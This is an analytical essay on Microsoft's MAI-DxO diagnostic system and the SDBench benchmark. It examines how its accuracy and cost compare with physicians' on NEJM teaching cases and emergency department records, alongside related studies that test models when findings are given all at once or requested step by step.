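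MAI-DxO's main scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only 56. AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56, so the wider set did not give MAI-DxO an advantage. A closer comparison comes from one run in the preprint, in which MAI-DxO on o3 worked on the same 56 cases and, like the physicians, made its requests one at a time. It was about four times as accurate as the physicians and cost about a third more.

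### Physicians with textbooks and the internet

Antipov reports that closed-book physicians in the Science paper solved 22.3% of the NEJM cases. Open-book physicians solved 36.1%, at an average cost of $4,725. The closed-book score is close to the preprint's 19.9%, which is more reassuring if the researchers tested new physicians than if they regraded the old answers.

When physicians could use reference material, MAI-DxO's lead over them narrowed from 61 percentage points to 47. It was fair to criticize the preprint's ban on looking things up, but the ban accounted for less than a quarter of the gap.

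That calculation assumes that the open-book and closed-book physicians were equally good. The project page gives no physician results, and the press reports don't say how many physicians were in the Science version or whether the same people worked under both conditions. If the open-book group was more experienced, that would explain some of the 14-point improvement.

The press reports also don't explain how the researchers kept open-book physicians from finding the published answers. The answers would be easy to find. One opening summary describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure, and the journal's article about him is titled *A 52-year-old man with fever, nausea, and respiratory failure*. The researchers may have blocked the journal's website or checked browsing records afterwards. But if some physicians found answers, the physicians' score is too high,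 and MAI-DxO's real lead is larger than 47 points.

It is also unclear whether "the internet" included chatbots. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the cases, so a physician who gave it the findings and accepted its answer would probably have scored well above the physicians' average of 36%. The low average suggests that few did this, either because chatbots were banned or because they chose not to use them this way. If chatbots were banned, the open-book condition resembles a doctor's office of several years ago more than one in 2026.

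### From "twice as accurate" to "four times"

Press reports use different ratios for the same result. MAI-DxO scored 83.2%, which is 2.3 times the open-book physicians' 36.1% and 3.7 times the closed-book physicians' 22.3%.

A Reuters report published in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune used the open-book figure, describing the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians using textbooks and the internet. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, and WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also say "more than twice".

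박 puts the 3.7 ratio in a subheading and explains in the text that it refers to doctors without reference material. The subheading applies the ratio to emergencies as well as rare diseases, although it was only 1.7 on the emergency department cases. The Indian news site ummid.com uses a higher figure in its headline, *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Its text gives 83%, 36% and 22%, so the 4 is presumably 3.7 rounded up.

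The preprint's budgeted configuration scored 79.9% and the physicians scored 19.9%, which supports the claim that the system scored four times as high. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that claim and noted that the physicians in the comparison were generalists who worked without search engines, colleagues, textbooks or AI.

The better ratio for comparing MAI-DxO with a working doctor is 2.3, because working doctors look things up. That ratio counts correct diagnoses, and counting errors gives a larger one. Open-book physicians missed 63.9% of the cases and MAI-DxO missed 16.8%, so the physicians made 3.8 times as many errors. The gap is 47 percentage points by either count.

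Most of that gap comes from the language model. GPT-5 alone led the open-book physicians by 43 points, and MAI-DxO added the other four.

### Was MAI-DxO cheaper than the physicians?

Reuters reported that diagnosis costs less when MAI-DxO plans the tests than when doctors do. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) also reports lower estimated testing costs, along with higher accuracy. Both claims are true of only some configurations of the system.

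| Configuration | Cost compared with physicians in the same version | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint: closed-book physicians | | $14,900 |
| Preprint: MAI-DxO, budgeted | 19% lower | $3,000 |
| Preprint: MAI-DxO, no budget | 60% higher | $5,800 |
| Science: open-book physicians | | $13,100 |
| Science: MAI-DxO, tighter budget | 72% lower | $1,600 |
| Science: MAI-DxO, looser budget | 53% lower | $2,800 |
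| Science: MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 15% higher | $6,500 |

The 83% accuracy and the savings come from different runs. Antipov is right that the results do not show AI always choosing the cheaper route to a diagnosis. But this makes little practical difference, because a run about two points less accurate cost less than half of what the physicians spent.

The last column divides average cost per case by accuracy. By this measure, every configuration of MAI-DxO was much cheaper than the physicians.

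MAI-DxO's most accurate configuration, which had no budget limit, might be cheaper overall than the open-book physicians, since a patient with a wrong diagnosis usually needs more tests. It cost $706 more per case but correctly diagnosed 47 more patients in every 100, which works out to about $1,500 per additional correct diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis leads to more than $1,500 of further testing on average, this configuration costs less in the end. An MRI and a few blood tests can easily cost that much at US hospital prices.

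The physicians could probably have spent less if asked to. The preprint's account of their instructions mentions no budget, whereas budgeted MAI-DxO received a running cost estimate. Giving physicians the same estimates would make the comparison fairer but probably wouldn't improve their accuracy.

### Twenty-five questions before the first test

The physicians and MAI-DxO also worked differently. In the Science version, MAI-DxO reportedly asked 25.5 questions before ordering its first test, while physicians asked 5.6.

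Under the preprint's pricing rules, a visit with 25 questions costs no more than one with five, so it makes sense to take a long history before ordering any tests.

However, asking questions took the physicians time. In the preprint, they made about 14 requests per case in 11.8 minutes, or one every 51 seconds, including time to read the reply and think. At that pace, 20 more questions would add 17 minutes to each case and more than double its length. MAI-DxO could send five questions in one turn, so it could ask 25 in five turns.

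The questions also differ in how many items they cover. In the Erdheim-Chester run, a single question from MAI-DxO asked about chest pain, cough, palpitations, fever, night sweats, weight change, abdominal discomfort, and changes in urine or bowel habits. A person asking a patient about these aloud would expect to stop for an answer after each one. At that rate, 25 questions could cover well over a hundred items.

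Some of the difference in strategy therefore comes from the chat window and the price list, so the benchmark does not show that physicians in a clinic ask only five or six questions before ordering a test. It is unknown how much the extra questions contributed to MAI-DxO's accuracy. Limiting MAI-DxO to six questions before its first test would show this. Another useful experiment would give physicians a form of prewritten standard questions, so that they could send 25 with one click.

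### Patients a generalist would refer

The most common criticism is that the study tested the wrong doctors. According to 박 and Сизов, the technology news site TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and that neither took part. WFMD makes the same point about the Science results.

Nori and colleagues largely accept it. They give the example of a patient with an undiagnosed cancer. A primary care doctor forms some initial ideas and refers the patient to a cancer specialist, who runs advanced tests that a generalist would not normally manage. SDBench has no referral option, so the generalist has to do both jobs. A physician who recognizes a probable blood cancer and would refer the patient to the right clinic gets no credit unless they also name the specific cancer.

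The researchers recruited only generalists because the cases covered a wide range of diseases. A kidney specialist would be at a disadvantage on a brain infection, and matching each case to the right specialist would give away part of the answer, since a heart specialist who receives a case knows that someone already suspects the heart. A fair test of specialists would let a generalist start the case and choose which specialist to call, for a fee, and would score the two together.

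Generalists are also used to a different mix of diseases from the one in the benchmark. The Stack's subheading, "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?", refers to the advice to medical students that hoofbeats usually mean horses, meaning that a common disease is the more likely diagnosis. Suppose that a set of symptoms occurs in 10% of patients with a common disease and 90% of patients with a rare one. In a clinic that sees 1,000 patients with the common disease for every one with the rare disease, about 99% of the patients with these symptoms have the common disease. In a set of teaching cases with equal numbers of both, only 10% of them do, so a doctor who names the common disease out of habit would be wrong 90% of the time.

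MAI-DxO had an advantage over the physicians because its developers could see its scores on 248 cases of the same kind and adjust its prompts, while the physicians got no feedback on any case. A good doctor would probably start to suspect rarer diseases after working through a dozen cases and seeing the right answers, and such a practice round would be easy to add.

A study of more ordinary cases suggests how much the mix of diseases affects scores. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared eight physicians with Doctorina, a clinical AI system, on 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish. The physicians' main diagnosis matched the reference in 57.0% of cases and Doctorina's in 82.0%. When a match with one of the reference's alternative diagnoses also counted, the scores were 85.0% and 97.3%.

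Physicians do much better on cases closer to their own work, and better still when a reasonable alternative diagnosis counts as correct. The AI system was ahead on both measures, but by 25 and 12 points rather than 47. The two studies used different physicians, languages and systems, so the smaller gap only roughly indicates what MAI-DxO's lead might be in primary care. Satalkin's consultations were also synthetic, and real patients may be harder for both physicians and AI.

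### Working alone

Doctors ask colleagues about puzzling patients, but the physicians in the preprint could not. They also could not use textbooks, care guidelines or language models. Nori and colleagues list these restrictions among the study's limitations. Antipov reports that the physicians in the Science version also worked individually.

Colleagues would help more if they solved different cases from one another. Suppose five open-book physicians each have a 36% chance of solving any given case.

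| How the five physicians' successes overlap | Cases that at least one of them solves |
|---|---|
| All five solve the same cases | 36% |
| Their successes are independent | 89% |

Real physicians would fall somewhere between the two rows, because some cases are harder for everybody. A team would also have to recognize the right answer when one member suggested it. Still, the second figure is higher than MAI-DxO's score, so a team might plausibly match MAI-DxO.

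The researchers already have relevant data. Physicians made 13 or 14 attempts at each case in the preprint, so the researchers could count the cases that at least one physician solved. They could also simulate teams by drawing five answers at random and having another physician choose the best, which is roughly what MAI-DxO's ensemble does with its panels. The preprint charts individual clinicians' scores on each case but does not analyze pooled answers.

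### Twelve minutes in a chat window

The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, which is short for a disease that took a hospital days or weeks to identify. They could have taken longer, since their sessions had no time limit, but they knew that the researchers wanted as many cases as possible, and they had no patient waiting for the result. They also got no feedback, so someone who was getting four cases out of five wrong had little reason to slow down.

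The simulation also removes the waiting time in which doctors often do their thinking. In a hospital, a biopsy result may take several days, and the doctor can use that time to read about the candidate diseases or discuss the patient with a colleague. On SDBench the result appears almost immediately. This doesn't disadvantage a language model, since it doesn't think about a case between turns.

The preprint doesn't report whether physicians who took longer were more accurate. Those who spent more on tests tended to be, which suggests that thoroughness helped, but better doctors may also know of more tests worth ordering. A plot of accuracy against time would be informative, particularly for the open-book physicians, who needed time to look things up.

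The text format also handicaps doctors more than the AI systems. A doctor in the room with a patient may notice bleeding gums during ordinary conversation, but in the chat window the doctor has to think to ask about the patient's mouth. Doctors train for years to pick up such signs and can't use that skill in SDBench, whereas off-the-shelf models and MAI-DxO do all their work in text anyway.

The format helps the physicians in one respect, because scans and biopsies arrive as written findings and a family doctor doesn't have to interpret an MRI that they would normally send to a radiologist. Antipov notes that MAI-DxO also didn't have to read images, examine a living person or deal with incomplete answers. In a real clinic, physicians could again use skills they already have, but MAI-DxO would need skills that this study didn't test.

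The combined effect of these handicaps is hard to estimate. The researchers have so far removed only one, the lack of reference material, which added about 14 points to the physicians' score. If more time, a colleague and a chance to see the patient each added ten points, the physicians would reach 66%, still 17 points behind MAI-DxO. The ten-point figures are guesses, and pooling answers could add much more. But the example shows that removing several moderate handicaps together could eliminate most of MAI-DxO's lead, even though removing any one of them could not.

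### One doctor or a whole hospital?

In the preprint, Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare an advanced AI system with an individual physician or with a team of generalists and specialists, as in a hospital. They argue that medicine divided into specialties because nobody can master all of it. Hospitals therefore combine generalists, who know a little about many diseases, with specialists, who know a great deal about a few. A language model can have both kinds of knowledge, so it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to match it across the full range of NEJM cases.

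This explains why the physicians scored so low, but it also weakens the claim that the system is "superhuman", a word the researchers use in the heading of that discussion. If no single doctor could be expected to do well, beating single doctors is a modest achievement by the standards of a hospital. Microsoft's 2025 announcement, as The Stack quotes it, described these as "cases that expert physicians struggle to answer". The physicians in the preprint were experienced, but they were not experts in the diseases they had to diagnose.

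The Science paper reportedly states that the study does not show that the AI outperforms specialists or teams. That is correct, since the researchers tested neither.

The hospitals' own results don't show how well teams of doctors would score on the benchmark. Doctors eventually diagnosed all 304 cases, but unsolved cases do not become teaching cases, so the success rate would be 100% however good or bad the teams were. The doctors also had no limit on time or tests, and nobody has calculated what their work would cost under SDBench's rules.

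The right comparison depends on where someone wants to use the system. In a rural clinic hours from the nearest specialist, the alternative to MAI-DxO may be one generalist with an internet connection, so the open-book score of 36% is relevant. Dominic King of Microsoft, quoted by Сизов, calls the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in health care. Nori and colleagues expect the largest benefits in remote and poorly resourced places. But a rural clinic may not be able to order many of the tests that MAI-DxO requests, so the system's accuracy there could be lower.

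In a large teaching hospital, the alternative is a team of doctors, and testing one would be feasible. The preprint's physicians spent about 150 hours on their 764 diagnoses. Four doctors from different specialties, working together for half an hour on each of the 56 cases, would need 112 hours in total. Teams would be harder to schedule than individuals, but the chat window, the Gatekeeper and the Judge could stay the same.

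Many hospitals would probably start by giving the system to their doctors. The preprint did not test physicians working with MAI-DxO, and press reports on the Science paper describe no such test. A physician who solves 36% of cases alone might reach 83% by accepting every suggestion. They could do better than that by catching the system's mistakes, or worse by rejecting unfamiliar diagnoses, which are often correct in these cases.

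## Tests on the same case series with all findings given at once

McDuff and colleagues at Google have already tested doctors working with a language model on NEJM cases. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, they presented each case as a redacted report, so nobody had to request findings, and asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

### AMIE and twenty physicians

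The model was AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which Google had optimized for diagnostic reasoning. Each of the 302 cases went to two of the 20 participating internal medicine physicians. Both first wrote their own list of possible diagnoses without help. One, chosen at random, then revised their list using search engines and standard medical references, while the other could also use AMIE.

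| | Right disease first on the list | Right disease in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Physicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |

AMIE did better than the physicians even though it received only the text and they also saw images and tables. Its longer lists were not the reason, because it still scored about 59% when the researchers cut them to the length of the physicians' unaided lists, which had a median of six diagnoses.

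The table understates how much AMIE helped, because the AMIE group started from a lower score. Physicians using AMIE added the right disease to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 62. Those using search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12, a net gain of 25. Subtracting these gains from the final scores gives starting scores of about 31% for the AMIE group and about 36% for the search group, so AMIE added about 21 points and search about 8.

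Physicians with AMIE still scored 7 points below AMIE alone. They may have rejected some of its suggestions, or never seen them, since they asked it a median of two questions per case. They put the right disease first about as often as physicians with search did. AMIE seems to have helped them think of more diseases, but not to have helped much in choosing between them. If doctors used MAI-DxO in the same way, they could score well below MAI-DxO alone.

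### o3 and the expert discussants

Newer models score much higher. In the original version of *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave models the opening presentation of 377 cases from 2015 to 2025. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right disease first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top-ten score was 78% and Claude 4 Sonnet's was 69%. When asked for the next test instead of a diagnosis, o3 made an appropriate choice in 98% of cases, though someone else had already chosen all the earlier tests.

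The paper compares o3 with McDuff's physicians, who could use search and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 24% of cases and in their top ten in 45%. Those physicians worked on a different selection of 302 cases, so o3's 36-point lead in first-place diagnoses is approximate. The grading also adds some error, because GPT-4.1 decided whether a list contained the right disease, and it agreed with physicians on 86% of the 1,467 lists used to check it.

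The experts who discussed the cases at the hospital's conferences are a more demanding comparison. For cases from the 2000s and 2010s, Buckley and colleagues report 87% for o3 and 86% for the experts. This measure must be looser than ranking the correct diagnosis first, which o3 did in only 60% of cases. Still, the experts had the same case presentation and did about as well as o3, while generalists with search did far worse. This suggests that MAI-DxO's lead would be much smaller against doctors with the right expertise.

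o3 also depended on written descriptions. On 356 cases with only the images and tables, its top-ten score was 40%. Those runs left out the patient's history as well, so poor image reading explains only part of the drop.

Other teams have since used similar measures. In Brodeur and colleagues' 2026 study in Science, OpenAI's o1 listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases and put it first in 52%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* reports how often the right disease appeared on each model's list, averaged over 20 runs per case. Averaging removes much of the chance variation in a single run.

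### A top-ten list and a single answer

SDBench scores a single diagnosis. A model that always ranked the right disease second would score 0% on that measure but 100% on a top-ten measure. In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO had the right disease second on its list before the IgG4 blood test. That list would count as a success under top-ten scoring, but if MAI-DxO had stopped there and named its first choice, its answer would have been scored as wrong on SDBench.

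A list of possible diagnoses is useful to a doctor who can still order tests, but starting a patient on chemotherapy requires a single, correct diagnosis.

Requiring a single diagnosis is also harsher when the diagnostician has only the case presentation and cannot order the decisive test, because ranking the correct disease second may be reasonable at that stage.

Which model scores higher can depend on the measure. On 70 cases, AMIE included the correct disease anywhere in its list more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 ranked it first slightly more often, but that difference was not significant.

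HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models did well on final diagnoses but worse on differential diagnoses. The researchers must have graded the differential lists on something besides whether they included the correct disease, such as completeness, or asked for them earlier in the case. If they had checked the same list for the correct disease in first place and then anywhere in the top ten, the second score could not have been lower.

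### Why SDBench scores are higher

A diagnostician who has to ask for findings should do worse than one who gets them for free. The published scores seem to show the opposite:

| | Case presentation given, right disease first | SDBench, single diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference material | 15.9% | 19.9% (preprint), 22.3% (Science) |
| Physicians who could look things up | 24.3% | 36.1% (Science) |
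| o3 alone | 60% | 78.6% (preprint) |

The most likely reason is that SDBench agents can order the decisive test. The Judge also accepts answers with minor omissions, the Gatekeeper sometimes invents helpful results, and the studies used different physicians and cases. Comparing scores from different studies therefore can't show how much having to gather information lowers accuracy. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model on the same cases with the same available evidence, once step by step and once with all findings given at once.

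When all findings were given at once, o3 scored about 36 points higher than physicians with search. On SDBench, where both had to ask for findings, GPT-5 on its own led open-book physicians by 43 points. So much of the models' lead probably comes from recognizing rare diseases in the findings, and less from asking better questions.

### The same models on the same cases

Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, tested seven models on the same 1,000 NEJM case reports, published between 1992 and 2026, in two conditions. In one, the model received the patient's history, the examination findings and every test result, including images. In the other, it started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, and had up to 50 turns to ask questions or order tests.

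A simulated patient answered in everyday language and volunteered nothing. If the hospital had not done a test, the simulation told the model it was unavailable rather than inventing results, as SDBench's Gatekeeper sometimes did. The scores below include partially correct answers, which identify the right category of disease but not the specific disease.

| Model | Full case | Stepwise | Loss in points | Diagnosing from GLM's transcripts |
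|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

Every model lost at least 24 points when it had to gather the findings itself. GPT-6 Luna ranked first when given the full case but third when it had to request findings. Encounters that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those that ended in a correct one, so the models were generally not failing because they stopped too soon.

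For the last column, the researchers took the questions, test orders and answers from GLM 5.3 Flash's encounters, removed its diagnosis, and had the other models diagnose the cases from what remained. Llama 4 Scout doubled its score and recovered about 70% of the points it had lost. GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher than GLM but remained 28 points below its own full-case result. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is gathering evidence, and that they reason well once they have it.

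Besides the evidence, the transcripts contain GLM's written readings of the images, which also helped models that are bad at reading scans. The test orders reveal what GLM suspected. Some of the weaker models' improvement may therefore come from using GLM's reasoning.

The losses of 25 to 37 points probably overstate how much accuracy the models lost by having to ask questions. The full case could include a biopsy result that was nearly enough to identify the disease. A model might also recognize a published case more easily from its full text than from one sentence, so memorization would raise the full-case score more. GPT-6 Luna, which had the largest loss, used nearly all of its 50 turns on a typical case and might have done better with more.

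It would be wrong to apply these losses to SDBench, because its rules are different and its stepwise scores are much higher. GLM got 36.6% of its cases fully correct stepwise, less than half of GPT-5's score on SDBench. Besides using different models, the two tests simulate cases differently. SDBench's Gatekeeper describes scans in words and fills in missing test results.

### GPT-5 outside the NEJM series

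*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with ten models, including GPT-5. It used 200 cases from each of five other collections and allowed 16 turns. GPT-5 averaged 81% with all the information and 57% when it had to ask. On cases from leading medical journals, its score fell from 75% to 47%, and it uncovered only 55% of the recorded facts. The simulated patient could reveal at most two facts per answer, which made it slow to get a complete history and probably made the drop larger.

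In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also fell, from 69% when it was given all the findings at once to 35% when it had to ask for them. In each of the matched studies, models did worse when they had to ask, but the size of the drop varied with the cases and the rules.

Long and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss. Their most elaborate method, REFINE, summarizes the findings, proposes a diagnosis, checks whether the evidence supports it, and gathers more evidence if it doesn't. This resembles the Dr. Challenger role and the confirmation step in MAI-DxO. A simpler method collects findings first and then diagnoses from a written summary.

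| GPT-5-mini, average over the five collections | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking without a special method | 40.7% |
| Asking, then diagnosing from a summary | 51.0% |
| REFINE | 51.5% |
| All information given | 74.9% |

The summary alone produced almost all of the improvement, which is further reason to compare MAI-DxO with a simpler prompt. With either method, GPT-5-mini still scored more than 20 points lower than it did with all the information.

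*MedClarify* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on cases from NEJM and two other collections, hiding one category of findings at a time. The model's score fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, and only 7.2 without symptoms. Symptoms may matter more in a stepwise encounter, where they help a doctor decide which tests to order, than in this experiment, where the model received all the other results anyway.

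### The missing run on SDBench

Nori and colleagues argue in the preprint that tests that give models all the findings at once risk overstating what the models can do. The matched studies support this argument, but the preprint reports no such test on SDBench's own 304 cases, and the press reports on the Science paper mention none.

Anyone with access to the cases could do such a run inexpensively by giving GPT-5 everything in the case file except the diagnosis and the discussion of it, and having the same Judge grade its answer. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% stepwise. If it scored 95% with the full case, having to gather the findings would account for the difference of about 16 points, and better questions and tests could recover some of it. If it scored 82%, MAI-DxO could gain little by choosing better questions, and most of the remaining errors would have to come from interpreting the findings.

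## Emergency department records and the planned study with patients

The Science paper's second set consists of 325 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The records come from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency department part of the MIMIC database. 凤凰网 describes the cases as common reasons for visiting an American emergency department. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly, and physicians 46.8%.

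### Teaching cases and hospital records

An NEJM case has one confirmed answer, but hospital records are notes that busy staff write for each other, and many don't contain a single explanation. Suppose an 80-year-old comes in after a fall, and doctors find a urinary infection, dehydration and an irregular heartbeat. They treat all three, and she improves and goes home, but nobody establishes which one made her fall. Using her case in a benchmark would require choosing one reference diagnosis, and a physician who answers "dehydration" could be marked wrong for a reasonable opinion.

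How the researchers chose the reference diagnosis therefore matters more here than for the NEJM cases. They could have taken it from the diagnostic codes in MIMIC records, which the hospital assigned at the end of each stay, or from discharge summaries, which the project page says the cases resemble in form. Neither that page nor the press coverage explains how the researchers derived a single reference diagnosis from each record, or whether physicians checked it.

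Discharge summaries are also written after the diagnosis is known, so they tend to include the findings that fit it and leave out those that turned out not to matter. If the Gatekeeper's case file came from such a summary, the agent would get tidier information than the emergency doctors had.

The records are less likely than the NEJM cases to be in language models' training data, because researchers need credentials to obtain them. MAI-DxO scored only 3 points lower on the records than on the NEJM cases, which is some evidence that it was not simply reproducing memorized articles, although the emergency cases may be easier.

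### Why the gap is narrower

| Science paper | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, closed-book physicians | 83.2% | 22.3% | 60.9 points |
| NEJM cases, open-book physicians | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 points |
| Emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 points |

The gap narrowed mostly because the physicians scored higher. Compared with the open-book result on the NEJM cases, they gained 10.7 points and MAI-DxO lost 2.9, a loss small enough to be chance. The physicians probably gained because generalists often see pneumonia and heart failure but may never have seen Erdheim-Chester disease. A language model's training text covers both common and rare diseases, so a more ordinary mix of diseases helps it less.

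The press reports don't say whether the physicians could look things up for the emergency cases. If they couldn't, the closed-book row is the right comparison, and the gap narrowed by 27 points instead of 14.

Bad reference diagnoses would also shrink the gap, because both sides would score zero on any case where nobody could reach the reference diagnosis. But this can't fully explain the smaller gap. MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% of the cases, so at most 19.7% were impossible. Even if that many were, the gap on the solvable cases would be 33.5/0.803, or about 42 points, which is still less than 47.

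I find it harder to explain why the physicians missed more than half of a set of common emergencies. Some of that must come from the test itself, since they worked alone in a chat window and had to commit to one diagnosis. Other studies of patients from the same hospital report much higher scores for physicians.

### Second opinions at three points in the visit

For *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients who came to Beth Israel Deaconess's emergency department during a two-week period and then went to a general medical ward or intensive care. They could not retrieve one patient's data, which left 79. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is an author of both this study and SDBench.

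Two internal medicine physicians set the reference diagnosis by reading each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits. They worked independently and then met to settle disagreements. This method takes far more work than using a discharge code, but it can correct a diagnosis that the hospital got wrong.

Two other internal medicine physicians and OpenAI's o1 then received only what the record contained at each of three points in the visit. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports that the researchers did not clean up the data before giving it to the model. The model and the physicians each wrote a list of possible diagnoses, which was cut to five for grading. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis or something very close.

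| Preprint, 79 patients | Main new information | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Main complaint, nurse's note, vital signs | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | History, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | Admitting team's history, examination and plan | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

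o1's lead over the better physician shrank from 11 points at triage to 4 at admission, where it amounted to three patients. The model was most useful when there was little to go on.

The version that Science published in April 2026 covers 76 patients. At triage, o1 was right for 67.1% of them and a physician for 55.3%, according to a table accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine. Judging by the preprint, this was probably the better of the two physicians in the study. The difference between o1 and the physician is nine patients (51 against 42), and each score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

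Graders can favour an answer if they recognize its source, so the researchers used a language model to put every list into the same format. When asked whether a list came from a human or a machine, the two graders answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. These two physicians had also set the reference diagnoses, though, and both co-wrote the study.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The model identified a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that as the cause.

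In this example, o1 gave a second opinion after a team had already diagnosed the clot, started treatment and written down its reasoning. Even at triage, the record included a presumptive diagnosis, and by the time of admission it also included the treating doctors' assessment and plan. The comparison with physicians is still fair, because they read the same notes. But the scores don't measure how well o1 would do if it had to question the patient itself.

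Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told the reporter that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department. He thought it would have been less impressive with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

### Systems that request information from the record

In Nature Medicine, Hager and colleagues (2024) tested earlier open models from the Llama 2 generation on Beth Israel Deaconess records of patients with one of four common abdominal conditions, including appendicitis. The models did worse than physicians when they received all the findings, and even worse when they had to request examinations and tests themselves. Any hospital doctor knows these diseases, so a lack of rare knowledge does not explain the poor results.

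By 2026 the result had reversed. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. MIRA worked in a closed copy of an electronic record system, where it could question a simulated patient and request procedures. The cases were 574 patients from the MIMIC database, each with one of eight diagnoses.

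Accounts of MIRA's accuracy differ, partly because the study has two sets of results. Ten physicians took part in a direct comparison on 311 of the 574 cases. The table with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists scores of 87.8% for the AI and 78.1% for the physicians. The physicians' score must come from the direct comparison, because it matches 243 correct answers out of 311 but no whole number out of 574. The AI's score could come from either set. If it also comes from the 311 cases, the AI got 30 more of them right than the physicians did.

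In the same table, the AI requested 53.5% of the procedures that graders considered relevant and the physicians requested 38.3%, yet both usually reached the right diagnosis. Doctors often don't need every test to diagnose a common disease, whereas in an NEJM case, missing the one decisive test can make the diagnosis impossible.

MIRA's simulated patient took its answers from the discharge summary, so MIRA has the hindsight problem too. Brodeur's team avoided it by using the notes that existed at each point in the visit.

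| Study | How participants got the findings | What they had to produce | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBench emergency set, 325 cases | Asked and ordered tests | One diagnosis | 80.3% | 46.8% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, triage, 76 cases | Read the record | Up to five diagnoses | 67.1% | 55.3% |
| Brodeur and colleagues' preprint, admission, 79 cases | Read the record | Up to five diagnoses | 79.7% | 75.9% and 68.4% |
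| Ferber and colleagues, 311 cases | Asked and requested procedures | A diagnosis, with eight diseases in the set | 87.8% | 78.1% |

The AI is ahead in every row, with different models, graders and physicians, so I think a good language model can diagnose text versions of emergency cases better than individual physicians can. The size of its lead varies widely, from 4 points to more than 30, and is largest on SDBench.

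Physicians also scored far lower on SDBench than in the other two studies. Part of the difference from Brodeur's physicians is that they could list five diagnoses instead of giving a single answer. Ferber's physicians also had to ask for information, yet they scored 78%. Ferber's set had only eight diseases, so a physician who had worked through 20 cases might have noticed the same few recurring, which would make the remaining cases easier. MAI-DxO also runs on GPT-5, which is newer than any model in the other two studies, and that alone could give it a larger lead.

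I would guess that MAI-DxO's lead over a competent hospital doctor on ordinary emergencies is 10 to 20 points rather than 33. Testing Ferber's physicians on SDBench's 325 cases would be a good way to check this.

### A rare disease in 10,000 patients

All of these patients were ill enough to stay in hospital. Most people who come to an emergency department go home the same day, many with a minor illness or nothing that a doctor can find. Neither set of cases in SDBench includes such people, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would raise a false alarm.

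False alarms matter most for rare diseases. In an invented example, 10,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and aching bones, and 10 of them have a particular rare disease. A system that recognizes the disease in 80% of those who have it, roughly MAI-DxO's accuracy, finds eight of them. Its usefulness depends on how often it also wrongly diagnoses the disease in the other 9,990.

| False alarms among people without the disease | People wrongly told they may have it | People correctly identified | Chance that a positive answer is right |
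|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 1% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 5% | 500 | 8 | 2% |

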